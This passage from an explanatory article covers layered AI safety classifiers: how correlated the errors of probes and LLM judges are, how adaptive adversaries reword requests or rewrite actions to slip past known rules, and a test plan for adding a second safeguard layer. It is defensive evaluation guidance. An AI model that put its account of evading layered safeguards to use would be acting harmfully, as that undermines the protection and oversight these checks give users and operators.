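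In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found similar gains with older models. Their probe read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations, such as those about medical advice, in which an AI's answer could have serious consequences. When the probe was unsure, a prompted or fine-tuned language model also scored the conversation, and the system averaged the two scores.

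In McKenzie and colleagues' main comparison, combining a probe with a second model separated high-stakes conversations from others better than either did alone, except when the second model was the strongest one, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Even adding a small fine-tuned Gemma model that did worse than the probe improved the result. McKenzie and colleagues infer that the detectors make different kinds of error, but they did not count how many errors the detectors shared.

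In the exception, the prompted Llama may have been so much stronger than the probe that the probe had little to add, or the two may have shared weaknesses because the probe reads that same model's activations. The Gemini probe and prompted Flash also share a base model, yet combining them still seemed to help. A shared base doesn't rule out a useful combination, though neither study compared a pair with a shared base to an equally accurate pair with different bases.

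### What an adversary changes

All of these tests used fixed sets of inputs, but a person trying to get past a safety system can reword a request after each refusal. The estimate of how often two layers fail together then depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) separate three questions that researchers often confuse.

| What stays the same | What the evaluator learns |
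|---|---|
| The harmful request, though its wording can differ for each layer | Whether the layers are weak on the same requests |
| The exact input | Whether the layers miss the same wording |
| The complete system, with the adversary free to choose any input | How often the adversary gets past everything |

Suppose an adversary can reword 30 of 100 harmful requests to get past layer A, and can reword the same 30 to get past layer B. If we count by request, the layers share all their failures. But if each layer catches every wording that got past the other, they share none when we count by exact input. The formula for joint misses applies only to exact inputs. Neither count measures how often the adversary could find a single wording that gets past both layers.

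Layers can also affect one another when they run together. If an early layer adds a safety instruction to a request, the next layer receives a different input from the one it was tested on. False alarms can be hard to predict for similar reasons. One assembled system that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with an estimate of 60% from separate measurements.

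In tests of seven safeguards, no pair's shared failures clearly exceeded the agreement between repeated runs of the same test without any safeguard.

An adversary could undo much of the benefit that Yang measured. The rules and the judge together missed 1.3% of harmful actions, but nobody had written those actions to avoid the rules. If an adversary knew the rules and rewrote the actions to avoid all of them, only the judge could catch those actions. The judge in the first table would then miss 10.5%, assuming the rewritten actions were no harder to judge than the originals. Kramár and colleagues likewise report that their methods did little to stop adversaries who adapt to the system.

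### A test plan for a second layer

An operator who already runs one classifier can decide whether to add another by measuring their shared errors with the earlier procedure and then following the steps below.

1. Decide in advance how many false alarms one prevented miss is worth. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages with 1% harmful content, adding a second layer with φ = 0.33 stops 6 more harmful messages and blocks 594 more harmless ones. It is worth adding only if a miss costs more than 99 false alarms.

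2. Collect enough harmful messages that the current layer misses. If the new layer catches 60 of 100 such messages, its true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If it catches 12 of 20, the rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Include kinds of message that neither layer's developers had in mind, since Yang's rules did far worse on cloud services than elsewhere.

3. Fix every prompt, threshold and weight before looking at the test results. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, offers a model for this. When it combines a text-based monitor with a probe, the combination learns only from scores on examples that the monitor and the probe had not trained on. Related examples also stay in the same part of the data, so that near-copies can't appear in both training and testing. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the researchers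 chose no setting by its test performance.

4. Compare the new layer with simpler changes at the same overall false-alarm rate. These include lowering the current layer's threshold, improving that layer and adding another layer of the same kind.

5. Run the layers together, in their real order, on both harmful and harmless messages. Keep the set-up the same as in the planned service. In Yang's tests, what the records list as the same version of Claude Sonnet raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions in one set-up and on 6 in another. If the system refers cases to people, measure how many harmful ones those people actually stop.

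6. Have skilled testers try to get past the assembled system, with time to adapt to it. Report their success separately from the results on fixed messages, because the two answer different questions.

7. Run the new layer in the background on real traffic before letting it block anything, and have people label a sample. A purely random sample will find few misses. In the example from step 1, the pair misses only 4 harmful messages in 10,000, so 1,000 random messages from those it passes would contain fewer than one on average. The operator can sample more heavily where the layers disagree or are unsure, and correct for this when estimating rates. Some of the sample still has to come from messages that both layers confidently passed, because the most confident shared misses are among them.

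8. Repeat the count of joint misses whenever the operator changes a model, a prompt or the policy, or when the traffic changes noticeably.
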